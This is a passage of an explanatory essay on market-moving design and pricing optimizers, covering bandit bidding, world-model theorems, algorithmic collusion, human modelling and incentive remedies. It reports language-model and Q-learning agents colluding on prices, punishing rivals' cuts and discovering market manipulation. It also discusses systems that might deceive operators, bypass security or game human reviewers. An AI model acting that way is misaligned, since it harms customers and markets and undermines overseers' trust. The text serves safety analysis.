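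In *Learn to Bid as a Price-Maker Wind Power Producer*, Singhal, Fochesato and colleagues describe a large electricity seller that has no model of its rivals. The day before delivery, the seller tells an auction how much power it will supply in each hour. If its turbines then produce more or less than that, it settles the difference in a real-time market:

revenue = day-ahead price × amount sold + real-time price × (amount generated − amount sold).

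A company that sells 10,000 megawatt-hours at €60, generates only 9,000, and buys the missing 1,000 at €100 earns €500,000. If the company is large, its bid affects both prices.

The usual way to find the best bid is a bilevel optimization like the toolmaker's, with a simulated auction as the inner problem. The simulation needs everyone else's bids, which the company can't see in advance, and one published version took up to three hours to solve a single problem. Singhal and colleagues avoid the simulation by using a contextual bandit. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and can find out which pays best only by playing them. "Contextual" means that the gambler gets some useful information before each play. The program works as follows:

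1. Before each auction, it reads a few forecasts about the market.

2. It treats every combination of forecasts and bid as a point in a space, and covers the space with overlapping regions. At first, a single region covers everything.

3. For each region that contains the current forecasts, it adds together the average revenue earned there, an allowance for the region's width and an allowance for chance, which shrinks with the number of trials.

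4. It picks the region with the highest total and chooses a bid from it at random.

5. At the end of the day, it updates the averages with the revenue from all 24 hours. Once a region's allowance for chance is no larger than its radius, the program adds a new region with half the radius around the latest bid.

Suppose revenue runs from 0 to 1, and two regions each have a radius of 0.25. The first has averaged 0.6 over 99 auctions and the second 0.5 over 9. The allowance for chance is √(log T / (1 + trials)), where T is the total number of auctions. With T = 15,252, the totals are 1.16 and 1.73, so the program bids from the second region. It will return to the first if the second keeps earning less. (The full rule also lowers any total that is implausibly high compared with nearby regions.)

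Singhal and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best possible bids goes to zero. The proof assumes that similar bids under similar forecasts earn similar revenue on average, and that the relation between forecasts, bids and revenue stays the same over time. The bandit compares what different bids earned, so it searches for the best bid after prices have responded, whereas the retraining procedures of performative prediction settle at the price-taking outcome.

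### The test on German data

The test used an imaginary trader selling the wind power from grid operator 50Hertz's area, about 20 of Germany's 68 gigawatts of wind capacity. For each hour from July 2022 to March 2024, Singhal and colleagues took the historical auction bids, replaced the trader's assumed bid with a new one and recalculated the price. For the real-time market, they fitted a straight line each day relating the price to the whole system's shortfall or surplus. The trader offered its power at a price of zero, so it only had to choose how much to sell, within a fixed distance of its wind forecast.

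The bandit earned less at first than a trader who sold the forecast amount, because it was still experimenting. By the end it had earned more than that trader, and more than one who calculated the best bid from the previous day's market data. Its earnings stayed below those of an "oracle" given the average revenue from every bid under every forecast. Each bid took about a tenth of a second to compute.

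The method based on the previous day's data did worst for most of the period, although Texas power companies could have earned almost the maximum by using rivals' bids from three days earlier. A likely reason is that the Texas companies submitted schedules that let the amount vary with the price, while the German trader had to commit to one amount. Wind on one day is also a poor predictor of wind on the next.

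The bandit was not as ignorant of the market as it first appears. One of its three forecasts is

day-ahead price + expected output × slope of the price,

which is what one more megawatt-hour adds to a large seller's revenue. Another is the slope of the real-time price. Somebody therefore has to estimate the price response at level 1 before the bandit starts, and the bandit learns how to use that estimate. In the test, Singhal and colleagues produced the forecasts by adding noise to historical values. They also assumed that the other participants act as price takers, and the historical bids could not react to the trader's new habits. So the bandit did without a counterparty model, but it still relied on a response model.

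### Why a plant designer can't learn this way

Learning by trial takes many bids. With the allowance for chance used in the test, the program needs about 9 bids in the first region before it can add a smaller one, then about 38, 154 and 616 as the radius halves each time. The space has four dimensions (three forecasts and one bid), and in the worst case, halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall takes at least 64 times as many auctions. Starting from the test's 15,252 auctions, that would take more than a century of hourly auctions. The actual shortfall can be much smaller than this limit. In the test, though, when Singhal and colleagues gave the trader more choices by letting it move further from its wind forecast, the oracle earned more but the bandit earned less.

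An engine maker that orders rhenium four times a year would need about 3,800 years to place 15,252 orders. A company that builds one chemical plant orders the reactor once, and by the time it learns whether the design was too expensive, construction is already under way. The market is also likely to change before an optimizer can learn enough from its own orders. An optimizer in this position has to know in advance how the market will respond to quantities nobody has tried.

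### What a buyer's choices reveal

A table of past results can contain a market model that nobody wrote into it. In the straight-line market, suppose a buyer has learned by trial that buying 30 units brings a gain of 1,500. Those units are worth 2,550 to it, so it must have paid 1,050, or 35 each. A buyer that knows its gain at every quantity therefore has enough information to work out the whole supply curve, even if no part of the program calculates a price.

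The buyer's orders alone can be enough to reveal the supply curve. Suppose an observer knows that the curve is a straight line, a + cq, and that the buyer always chooses the best order. When the buyer's marginal value is 100 − q, it orders 40 units. That is the best order for both 20 + 0.5q and 40 + 0.25q, so it doesn't identify the curve. If the observer also learns that the buyer would order 20 units when its marginal value is 60 − q, only 20 + 0.5q fits both orders. A buyer that chooses the best order for several different marginal-value schedules must therefore have information equivalent to the curve, although it may know very little if it does so for only one.

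Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a much more general result of this kind. An agent, in their paper, is any system that receives a goal and a record of what has happened and returns an action. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability, P. A goal can require up to n steps in order. Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate each P just by asking what the agent would do, with an error of at most

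√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose P is 0.3 and δ is 0.04. The error is at most about 0.09 if the agent can handle goals of 50 steps, and below 0.01 if it can handle goals of 5,000 steps. At 5,000 steps, the error is at most 0.03 even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one.

In the proof, an observer estimates a probability from the bets an agent chooses. Suppose the price of a metal jumps after a large order with probability 0.3. The agent's first action, left or right, selects a bet on what happens when it then places 20 large orders. Left wins if the price jumps at most k times, and right wins if it jumps more than k times. When k is 5, right is the better bet, with a 58 percent chance of winning. When k is 6, left is better, with a 61 percent chance. A good agent therefore switches from right to left at 6, and the observer estimates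 the probability as 6/20, or 0.3. An agent that makes mistakes may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

Richens and colleagues also tested this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

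### The exemption for short-term goals

The result requires goals that span more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing useful about the probabilities if all its goals concern only the next state. For example, a buyer that only wants a delivery tomorrow has to know which supplier is more likely to deliver, but not whether the chances are 90 and 80 percent or 20 and 10.

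Later work relaxes most of the theorem's other conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't fully see their surroundings, provided δ is below one half. It also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomise. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent performs well on average, and agrees that one-step goals don't require an accurate model.

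The wind trader treats every auction as a separate one-step problem, so the 2025 theorem doesn't apply to it. A plant designer that makes one purchase may be exempt for the same reason. But both may have to make that single decision well under many different conditions, and an earlier theorem covers this case.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that is told about a change in its environment and must choose well without practice. If it can do this for a large enough set of changes, one can work out from its choices an approximate causal model of which variables affect which others and how strongly. The approximation becomes exact as the choices become perfect.

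The proof again depends on finding the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose a part works equally well in either of two metals. Metal B costs $1,100 a kilogram. Metal A costs $1,000 when the recyclers are open and some higher price when they are shut. The observer asks which metal the agent would choose if the recyclers were shut with probability 10 percent, 20 percent and so on. If the agent switches to B when the probability reaches one third, the observer can work out that A costs $1,300 when the recyclers are shut, because its expected price is then $1,000 + $300/3 = $1,100, the same as B's. The observer can use the same method to find what causes the recyclers to shut. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, describes the intuition as working backwards from the agent's objective to its causes, then to their causes.

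Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't change its environment, so their theorem applies to a price taker. They expected the result to hold more widely. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version in which the agent's actions do affect its environment, which covers a price maker. They also demonstrated their method for extracting the model in environments with several agents.

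### How much of the market the theorems cover

These theorems prove that capable agents must have information about how the market responds, but not that the agents must represent the people in it. For a single purchase, the residual supply curve is enough, so no theorem could prove that a buyer must know what produced it.

The firm needs more information if it has to cope with changes in the market. In the invented metal market, it can get less metal at $1,200 once the other buyers have signed contracts for fixed amounts. To order correctly both before and after the contracts, the firm must have information about the other buyers' demand separately from the mines' supply. It still doesn't need to know why the other buyers want the metal.

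Whether an agent needs level 5 depends on which changes it has to handle. If it must also place good orders after hearing that a competitor's head of purchasing now expects a shortage, it has to know how that belief affects the price. A design optimizer could easily face tasks like this if it reads trade news or suppliers' emails, but not if it receives only quantities and prices.

Nayebi makes the general point that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test. Cifuentes identifies a related exception, which is that an agent can perform perfectly without knowing the hidden state of the world if its goals concern only what it can observe. This exception probably covers much of ordinary purchasing, because a buyer can see what it pays but seldom the supplier's costs or intentions.

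Hidden facts still matter when they change the best action. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that aren't told which environment they are in. Each agent follows a corridor to a fork and must reach either the upper or the lower end, but in half of the runs the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded 19 percent of the time, worse than the 50 percent it would get by guessing, because it often dithered at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded 75 to 88 percent of the time. When three kinds of these agents returned to the fork after trying one arm, a simple statistical test of their memory identified with 97 to 100 percent accuracy whether the controls were swapped.

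A buyer bargaining with one mine is in much the same position if it doesn't know whether a second mine would undercut the first. The buyer has to remember how the second mine behaved last time, but one fact, such as "this mine undercuts", is enough, without a theory of what the mine's owners are thinking.

Richens and colleagues prove that the information in a model is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. For a design optimizer, this means that a tool for one product at one set of prices may contain hardly any market model. A tool that designs well the first time, across thousands of products and changing markets, must contain a good deal of level 2 or level 3 information. It will also need separate information about supply and demand if one can change without the other.

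### Learners that punish price cuts

Some very simple programs behave in ways that economists usually explain with strategic reasoning about rivals. In Q-learning, a program keeps a table with one entry for each action in each situation. The entry estimates the long-run profit from taking that action. After each period, the program updates it:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + γ × best entry in the next situation).

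Here α sets the speed of learning, and γ sets how much future profit counts. The program often acts at random at first and less often later. When it sets prices, the situation can be just the price each firm charged last time. The table has no entries for a rival's costs, plans or beliefs.

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. They did so by punishing price cuts for several periods and then gradually raising prices again. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of such outcomes depends on timing and on what the programs can observe.

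Tran and Yu (2026) repeated this experiment as part of a larger study, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge, the Q-learners reached 0.73. When Tran and Yu forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the first program lost money by cutting.

Each entry in the table included the future profit that followed from an action, so the table reflected the rival's reaction without containing a model of the rival. An operator therefore can't rule out collusion by leaving models of competitors out of an optimizer. But Fish and colleagues point out that Q-learning needs long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit it, which raises doubts about whether real firms would use it for pricing.

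### Language models that set prices

Language models can start with what they learned in training instead of an empty table. Fish and colleagues had two of them set prices for competing firms in a simulated market like the one in the 2020 experiment. Each model saw all past prices and its own sales, and was instructed to maximise long-term profit. The instructions didn't describe how demand worked, suggest cooperation or mention that the competitor was a computer, and the models could communicate only through their prices.

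The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, though small changes in the instructions had a large effect. Profits came close to a monopolist's when the instructions repeated that long-term profit was the goal. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Fish and colleagues also found high prices with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those available when they began, and similar behaviour in auctions.

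Other experiments found collusion in different forms. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell and ended up dividing the products among themselves. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a language model rewrote the agents' instructions after each simulated market. The agents' behaviour became more stable, and the collusion carried over to other settings. A firm that automatically tunes its optimizer's instructions could produce collusion without intending to.

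### Strategy or artefact

High prices alone don't show that the models were punishing anyone. Two competing firms may both charge too much because they misunderstand their market.

Fish and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the models priced strategically. The models' prices tended to follow a competitor's past price up or down, as they would if the models rewarded high prices and punished low ones. The models also wrote about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced a model's notes with ones that recommended avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices.

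Tran and Yu object that prices can move together even when each firm does what is best for it this period. In their market, such a firm would match 29 to 44 percent of a competitor's price cut. They also doubt that a model's written reasoning reliably explains its actions. In their test, they copy a running market, force one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compare the other agent's reaction with what it does in the original. Both versions use the same random numbers, so the cut should be the main reason for any difference.

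Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards its actions bring. Some copies trained against themselves. Others trained against a tit-for-tat rival, which copied the agent's last price, or against a "cheater", which undercut it. They then paired each trained agent with its own copy. The table shows the main results, from one run for each kind of training.

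| Agent | Price level (0 competitive, 1 monopoly) | Share of a forced cut the other agent follows | Result for the agent that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 0.73 | 1.30 | Loses |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | Gains |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 | Loses |
| gpt-oss-20b, given instructions only | 0.13 | 0.23 | Unclear |
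| GPT-5.2, given instructions only | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear |

Agents trained against tit-for-tat and agents trained against the cheater charge nearly the same price and earn the same profit, but only those trained against the cheater punish a price cut. The agents trained against tit-for-tat learned that cutting their price would bring a cut in return, and they still act as if it would when a new competitor would do nothing. The agents trained against the cheater punish only weakly, and a 10 percent cut against them lost money in only four of nine training runs.

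The agent that trained against itself learned to add half a unit of currency to its cost. The resulting price happened to be close to the competitive price, so the agent seemed to understand the market. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, the correct markup also became ten times as large, but the agent still added half a unit.

A fixed trading rule can look like collusion too. Tran and Yu ran a version of Kyle's market in which two informed traders each choose how much to buy. If each trader always orders one unit for every unit of the asset's value, the paper's collusion score is 4 × (1 − 1.41/s), where s measures the amount of random trading. The same rule therefore scores 0, which means perfect competition, when s is 1.41, and 1, which means a full cartel, when s is about 1.89. In their experiments, Qwen3-0.6B learned this rule and earned as much as a cartel would,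 although neither trader reacted to the other and a trader on its own behaved the same way.

Q-learners in this trading market also traded too little, which took them 86 percent of the way from competition to a cartel. The traders did not punish each other, and any one of them could have gained by trading more. The likely cause is a flaw in how they learn. Random trading sometimes makes a large order lose money, and a Q-learner then stops trying large orders before it has learned that they are profitable on average.

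The evidence so far favours the artefact explanation for most of the language models that Tran and Yu tested. Of the nine models that set prices without extra training or instructions to punish, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Under Fish and colleagues' instructions, it matched a forced cut almost exactly. But only two of its eight sessions reached a cartel-like outcome, and its average profit was 27 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This is limited evidence of how such models would behave in a real market.

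Tran and Yu also found that no language model learned by trial to start the costly price war that would have deterred the cheater, even though it would have been profitable, because the models hardly ever tried one. When the researchers forced price wars during training, the models learned to use them, but in three of four runs they did so mainly in situations like those where the price wars had been forced. An optimizer that understood its rival's incentives could work out, before trying a price war, that it would be profitable. Level 4 knowledge is therefore most valuable for actions that are expensive to try and rarely come up in training.

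### Optimizers that start with knowledge of people

A design optimizer built on a pretrained language model starts with whatever its training text contained about metal markets, purchasing managers and price wars. Fish and colleagues consider this one reason such models can set prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. They don't know which parts of the training text lead the models to avoid price wars, and current methods can't reliably identify them.

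*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents able to carry out a wide range of intentions stated in language must contain partial models of the world, which predict the results of the actions relevant to those intentions. For such an optimizer, it is more useful to ask whether it uses its market model and its knowledge of people than whether it must learn a market model.

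Reading an optimizer's explanations isn't enough to tell whether it relies on its own model of the market. Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one, while Fish and colleagues showed that changing a model's notes can change its prices. An operator can instead adapt the method of comparing two copies. Suppose the optimizer receives the supply curve 20 + 0.5q and correctly orders 40 units. The operator runs it again with the same curve and a note that the supplier's sales manager is desperate to meet a quarterly target. If the curve already includes everything the supplier will do, the best order is still 40, so an optimizer that now orders 30 in the hope of a lower price is relying on its own guess about the manager.

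The operator needs to repeat the comparison many times because language models' outputs vary even when nothing has changed. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies on their own computers, the copies agreed in 94 to 98 percent of calls. For models they reached through OpenAI's online service, agreement was only 23 to 45 percent.

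## Keeping knowledge of the market outside the design optimizer

An optimizer that can guess how desperate a sales manager is may buy metal more cheaply. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant give several reasons to do without that skill, mainly that it makes a system's designs harder to audit. They imagine an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Engineers first run it on invented cities, where its designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. If the system knows a lot about transit and little about people, a design that looks good is probably good. But if it also has a detailed model of how people judge designs, it may have found one that appeals to the judges more than it serves the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old tests instead of the subject, which makes a high score weaker evidence of what the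 student knows.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If somebody programs the wrong objective by mistake, a system that knows only about alloys will probably do less harm than one that knows about people, because a good psychological model makes it much easier to deceive operators or bypass their security. Two further arguments are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-seeking people might develop parts that pursue their own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk.

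Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a similar proposal, an AI that is extremely good with material objects but models minds only in ways its builders have approved. Under such a rule, a builder could allow the level 4 assumption that a mine's owners want profit but forbid a level 5 model of the mine's negotiator.

### The case against leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the approach is difficult. Even a transit problem contains a lot of information about the people who will ride the trains, and it is hard to turn a vague request into an exact objective without a model of what people mean.

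Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks these difficulties are nearly decisive. He argues that a useful system needs a lot of information about what people want, and that a system with this information can model people, whatever its builders call it. A developer who leaves it out will have a weaker product. The approach therefore makes sense only if developers can accept being less competitive, perhaps because one of them is far ahead or because governments have agreed on limits.

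A ban on human models also restricts oversight, because a system learns how people think when they correct its reasoning or its output. Shah also expects the safety advantage to shrink as systems improve. A system far more capable than people might quickly learn about them in order to get more resources, and nobody would have trained it to help them. Garrabrant now puts more weight on a different argument for the approach, that inspectors may be able to tell whether a system is reasoning about people at all, but not whether that reasoning is manipulative.

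They disagree less about design work. Shah thinks it is worth pushing AI toward physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. Choosing an alloy is engineering, while negotiating its price is much closer to sales, so both positions are compatible with having an optimizer choose the alloy and somebody else negotiate the price.

The research organisation LawZero is trying nearly the opposite approach. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a predictor that would model people as fully as possible but have no stake in what happens. Its training would never use feedback about the effects of its predictions, so it couldn't learn to favour predictions that change the world in a particular direction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, distinguishes between predicting what agents will do and choosing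 predictions in order to influence them. A firm could use such a predictor to estimate how a mine would respond to different orders, and pass only the resulting prices to its design optimizer. However, LawZero is still developing the system, and a forecast that people act on can change the outcome it predicts. Fornasiere and colleagues plan to address this by training the predictor on questions about how likely an event would be if the predictor gave a particular answer, but they say that ensuring accurate answers to these questions is an open problem.

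An optimizer built on a pretrained language model already contains a lot of information about markets and people. Developers can filter some subjects out of the training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it did this with hazardous biosecurity material for one of its models. Filtering out human behaviour would be much harder, because people appear in almost all writing. Most firms can realistically control only the market information they add, and they have at least five ways to limit it.

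### Capping purchases, or accepting the loss

A cap on purchases keeps the price list accurate by limiting how much the firm can move prices. In the straight-line market, the price starts at 20 and rises by 0.5 with each unit, and the best possible gain is 1,600. A firm that wants to raise the price by no more than 10 percent can buy only 4 units, for a gain of 304. With a limit of 1 percent, it can buy only 0.4 units, for a gain of 32. A cap of 40 units would allow the full 1,600, but choosing that cap requires knowing the slope.

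A looser standard allows price effects as long as ignoring them costs less than about one percent of spending. If the elasticities in the invented metal market stay the same and e is 1, this limits a firm to a market share just under 10 percent. The firm buying 30 tonnes out of 100 would have to change its designs to use about two thirds less metal.

A cap can also fail to keep the firm from moving prices. If five product teams each run an optimizer with a cap of 9 tonnes, the firm can still buy 45 tonnes. Or an optimizer may switch to an uncapped substitute with an even smaller market.

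Letting the optimizer act as a price taker costs much less. The optimizer then needs only the current price, and it settles on an order of 53.3 units, which gains 1,422, or 89 percent of the maximum. A firm that cares about its suppliers might not count the whole shortfall as waste, since the suppliers gain more from the larger order than the firm loses. But the loss grows with the slope of the supply curve and the number of substitutes the optimizer can find. Somebody also has to smooth the orders.

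### Handing over a fixed curve

The firm's analysts can estimate a supply curve, freeze it before the design work starts, and give the optimizer no other information about the market. The analysts can use anything they know, including a rival's likely plans, but the optimizer receives only level 2 knowledge. If the curve is right, the optimizer reaches the full gain of 1,600.

The curve will be wrong if suppliers change their prices in response to the optimizer's buying rule, as the single mine did. A strong optimizer also tends to pick alloys whose costs the analysts have underestimated. Suppose 100 alloys would all cost the same, but the analysts' estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percent. The estimate for the alloy that looks cheapest will be about 25 percent too low on average, or about 15 percent if there are only ten alloys. The analysts should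 therefore re-estimate the chosen alloy's curve with fresh data before anyone orders the metal.

They should also limit the optimizer's follow-up requests. An optimizer that can request new curves for a strike, a rival's new engine or a change in contracts will gradually collect the information in a level 4 model, much as the observer in the world-model theorems recovers a model from an agent's answers.

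### Asking for several designs

The optimizer doesn't need the market price. The firm can run it at several trial prices and let people decide which of the resulting designs to build.

| Trial price | Units the design needs | Price the firm would pay | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 1,200 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 80 | 20 | 30 | 1,200 |

People who know the supply curve can fill in the last two columns and choose the design for a trial price of 60. The firm will pay only 40 per unit, but the full cost of the last unit, including its effect on the price of the others, is 60. The trial prices don't have to be exactly right. If the firm had tried only 50 and 70, either design would have gained 1,500.

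This method can miss the best design when the best choice is a mixture. In the earlier example of two metals, B costs $1,100 a kilogram, and the price of A rises from $1,000 to $1,200 as more of the parts use it. The optimizer makes every part from A at any trial price below $1,100 and every part from B at any price above it, so it never returns the cheapest plan, which makes a quarter of the parts from A. The firm can avoid this by finding the best design for each quantity of A instead of each price, but the number of runs then becomes the main limit. Testing five quantities of each metal takes 25 runs for two metals and nearly 10 million for ten, so this makes sense only for the few inputs whose prices the firm moves.

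The unused designs can still be valuable because the firm can fall back on them in negotiations. The larger drawback is that someone outside the optimizer must know the market well and choose between complicated designs.

Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument applies to that choice. An optimizer with a good model of the reviewers could offer one attractive design beside several that the model predicts they will reject. The comparison is more trustworthy without such a model, but people can still introduce a bias. If engineers keep adjusting the optimizer until they like what it produces, they select for designs they approve of, whether or not the designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than that from a system that optimizes against its own model of the reviewers. A firm that trains the next version on which designs people bought would lose much of this protection.

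### Fixing the price before the design starts

A contract can make a fixed price list correct even for a very large buyer. If suppliers agree to sell the firm any quantity at 46.7, the optimizer orders 53.3 units and gains 1,422. If the firm contracts for 40 units at 40 each, it can gain 1,600, but it has to know before it has a design that it will need 40 units.

A wrong guess can be expensive. Suppose the firm in the invented market contracts to buy 30 tonnes at $1,000 a kilogram, and the optimizer then finds a design that needs only 20. The extra 10 tonnes cost $10 million. Selling them lowers the market price to about $800, so the firm recovers only about $8 million. Ford's separate buyers and engineers may have created the same problem with palladium, on a far larger scale. An option, which gives the firm the right but not the obligation to buy at a set price, would avoid the surplus,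 though the supplier will charge for it.

The contract method removes market knowledge from the optimizer by leaving the hardest part to the negotiators. They may need level 4 or level 5 knowledge to get a good price, and they must use it while the design is still uncertain.

| Method | Level inside the optimizer | Level needed outside | Gain, out of 1,600 | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
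| Cap of 4 units | 0 | 1, to set the cap | 304 | Several small buyers exceed it together |
| Price taker | 0 | 1, to estimate the loss | 1,422 | Orders swing, or the loss grows as the optimizer improves |
| Fixed curve | 2 | 2 to 5 | 1,600 | Suppliers change, or the optimizer exploits errors in the curve |
| Several designs | None for that input | 2 or higher | 1,500 to 1,600 | The best mixture is missing, or there are too many runs |
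| Contract first | 0 | 4 or 5 | 1,422 or 1,600 | The firm commits to the wrong amount |

For one or two important inputs, asking the optimizer for the best design at each of several quantities looks like the best of these methods, because it gives up little of the gain and leaves knowledge of the market with the people who buy the metal. When the optimizer's demand moves the prices of a large share of the inputs, a fixed price curve is more practical, but it also changes what the optimizer is rewarded for.

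### How a curve rewards moving the price

*Performative Prediction* (2023) distinguishes learning, in which a model improves its results under present conditions, from steering, in which it improves them by shifting the conditions in its favour. When the buyer in the straight-line market cuts its order from 53.3 units to 40, it gains an extra 178 entirely from steering, because the smaller order would leave it 89 worse off if the price stayed at 46.7.

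Buying less to keep the price down is usually ordinary business. But a score that counts profits from price changes also rewards a trader for pushing a price up in order to sell at the top, which many countries prohibit.

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) tested whether a program would discover market manipulation without its builder suggesting it. The simulated market had one stock and 900 ordinary traders, who responded partly to the stock's underlying value and partly to recent price trends. The program's strategy was a list of 800 actions, each one to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A genetic algorithm kept the most profitable lists, combined them and changed some actions at random, over 1,500 generations of 10,000 lists each.

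Under the winning list, the program bought heavily at the start, which raised the price. Traders who followed trends then pushed it higher, and the program sold to them. When Mizuta repeated the search with prices that didn't respond to the program's trades, the program found no such scheme and mostly bought the stock while it was cheap. Mizuta ran the full search only once, so the result shows that manipulation can emerge but not how often it does. Still, the comparison supports training an optimizer on prices that don't respond to its trades.

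An optimizer that can learn from its own trades may find ways to manipulate prices even if the response curve is withheld. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained a program in a simulated market where it had to finish with no shares, so any expected profit came from its effect on prices. They compared it with a method that knew the correct formula for price impact but had to estimate its parameters from the same amount of data. When random price movements were moderate, the program found profitable manipulation and outperformed the formula method. The formula method did better when the movements were small, and both failed when they were large. The permanent impact in this market barely increased with trade size, which is the kind of response that Huberman and Stanzl proved open to manipulation. A real market might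 not offer this opportunity, but an optimizer trained in a badly built simulator could still learn to attempt manipulation.

The shape of the curve therefore matters as well as its accuracy. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained a large trader in a market with 20,000 small ones. Over 2,000 simulated days, the large trader went through 8 to 11 cycles of buying, pushing up the price and selling, and earned 38 percent on average. In simplified equations for the same market, replacing the square-root price response with a straight line eliminated the self-sustaining cycles.

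That result needs some caution because the model applies the square root to each day's trading separately, whereas the square-root law describes whole metaorders. A similar mistake made free money appear in the engineer's stock-trading model. Zhou and colleagues also contradict themselves about whether the small traders alone would be stable under a linear response, and they note that a trader can profit without a lasting cycle. An analyst should therefore test a curve for profitable round trips before handing it over.

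### Removing the incentive

Limiting an optimizer to the current quarter can fail to prevent schemes to move a price, even though most of them make their profit later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that the way developers choose between versions of a program can defeat such a limit. In one of their tests, a program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Simple learners that counted only the current round nearly always refused to cooperate, as intended. When the researchers repeatedly replaced the worst learners with copies of the best, the learners often began to cooperate, because selection favored the long-term strategy even though no learner's objective included the future.

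The same thing could happen in a purchasing department. Suppose two versions of an optimizer buy in separate but identical markets, where the price each quarter depends on the previous order. One always orders 53.3 units and gains 1,422. The other, because of a quirk, always orders 40 and gains 1,600. A manager who copies the more profitable version has selected for holding down the price, even if neither version has any information about supply.

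Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, a remedy that moves the learners between copies of the environment. If the two versions trade places every quarter, the one that orders 40 units gets the price of 46.7 left by the other and gains 1,333. The one that orders 53.3 gets a price of 40 and gains 1,778. Because holding down the price then helps the competing version, the manager no longer selects for it. In the simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its original level in most settings, but it didn't work well in a simulation of news recommendations, where the programs could improve their scores by changing what readers liked. They also found that one kind of learner failed the cooperation test in three of five runs even without selection between versions, because it didn't separate the effects of its present actions from those of its past ones.

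A more direct remedy is to change the objective. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an early version, based on an idea from Chris Olah. The system must choose the best action as if its choice had no effect on one quantity, and the value it assumes for that quantity must match the value that results. If that quantity is the price, the solution in the straight-line market is the price-taking order of 53.3 units. Taylor shows that a solution always exists if the system can choose at random, but it may be a poor one. With the two metals, the solution is for the firm to toss a coin between A and B, which costs more than always using B if the price responds at once.

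Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a more general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good objective for it and deliberate interference could do harm. One of their examples is the market price of an asset. The method counts the effects of an action on the reward except those that pass through the delicate part. For a buyer, that means choosing q to maximise

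value of q units − P(default order) × q.

The price is calculated from a default order that the optimizer can't influence, so the optimizer gets no credit for changing the price. The result depends heavily on the default. In the straight-line market, a default of zero units gives a price of 20, and the optimizer orders 80 units and gains nothing. With a default of 40, it orders 60 and gains 1,200. With a default of 53.3, it places the price-taking order and gains 1,422.

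Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the delicate part. Designers can keep it at its present value, as with a price list or a contract price. They can forecast it from its own past, as analysts might forecast the metal price without looking at the new design. Or they can simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy, such as repeating last year's order.

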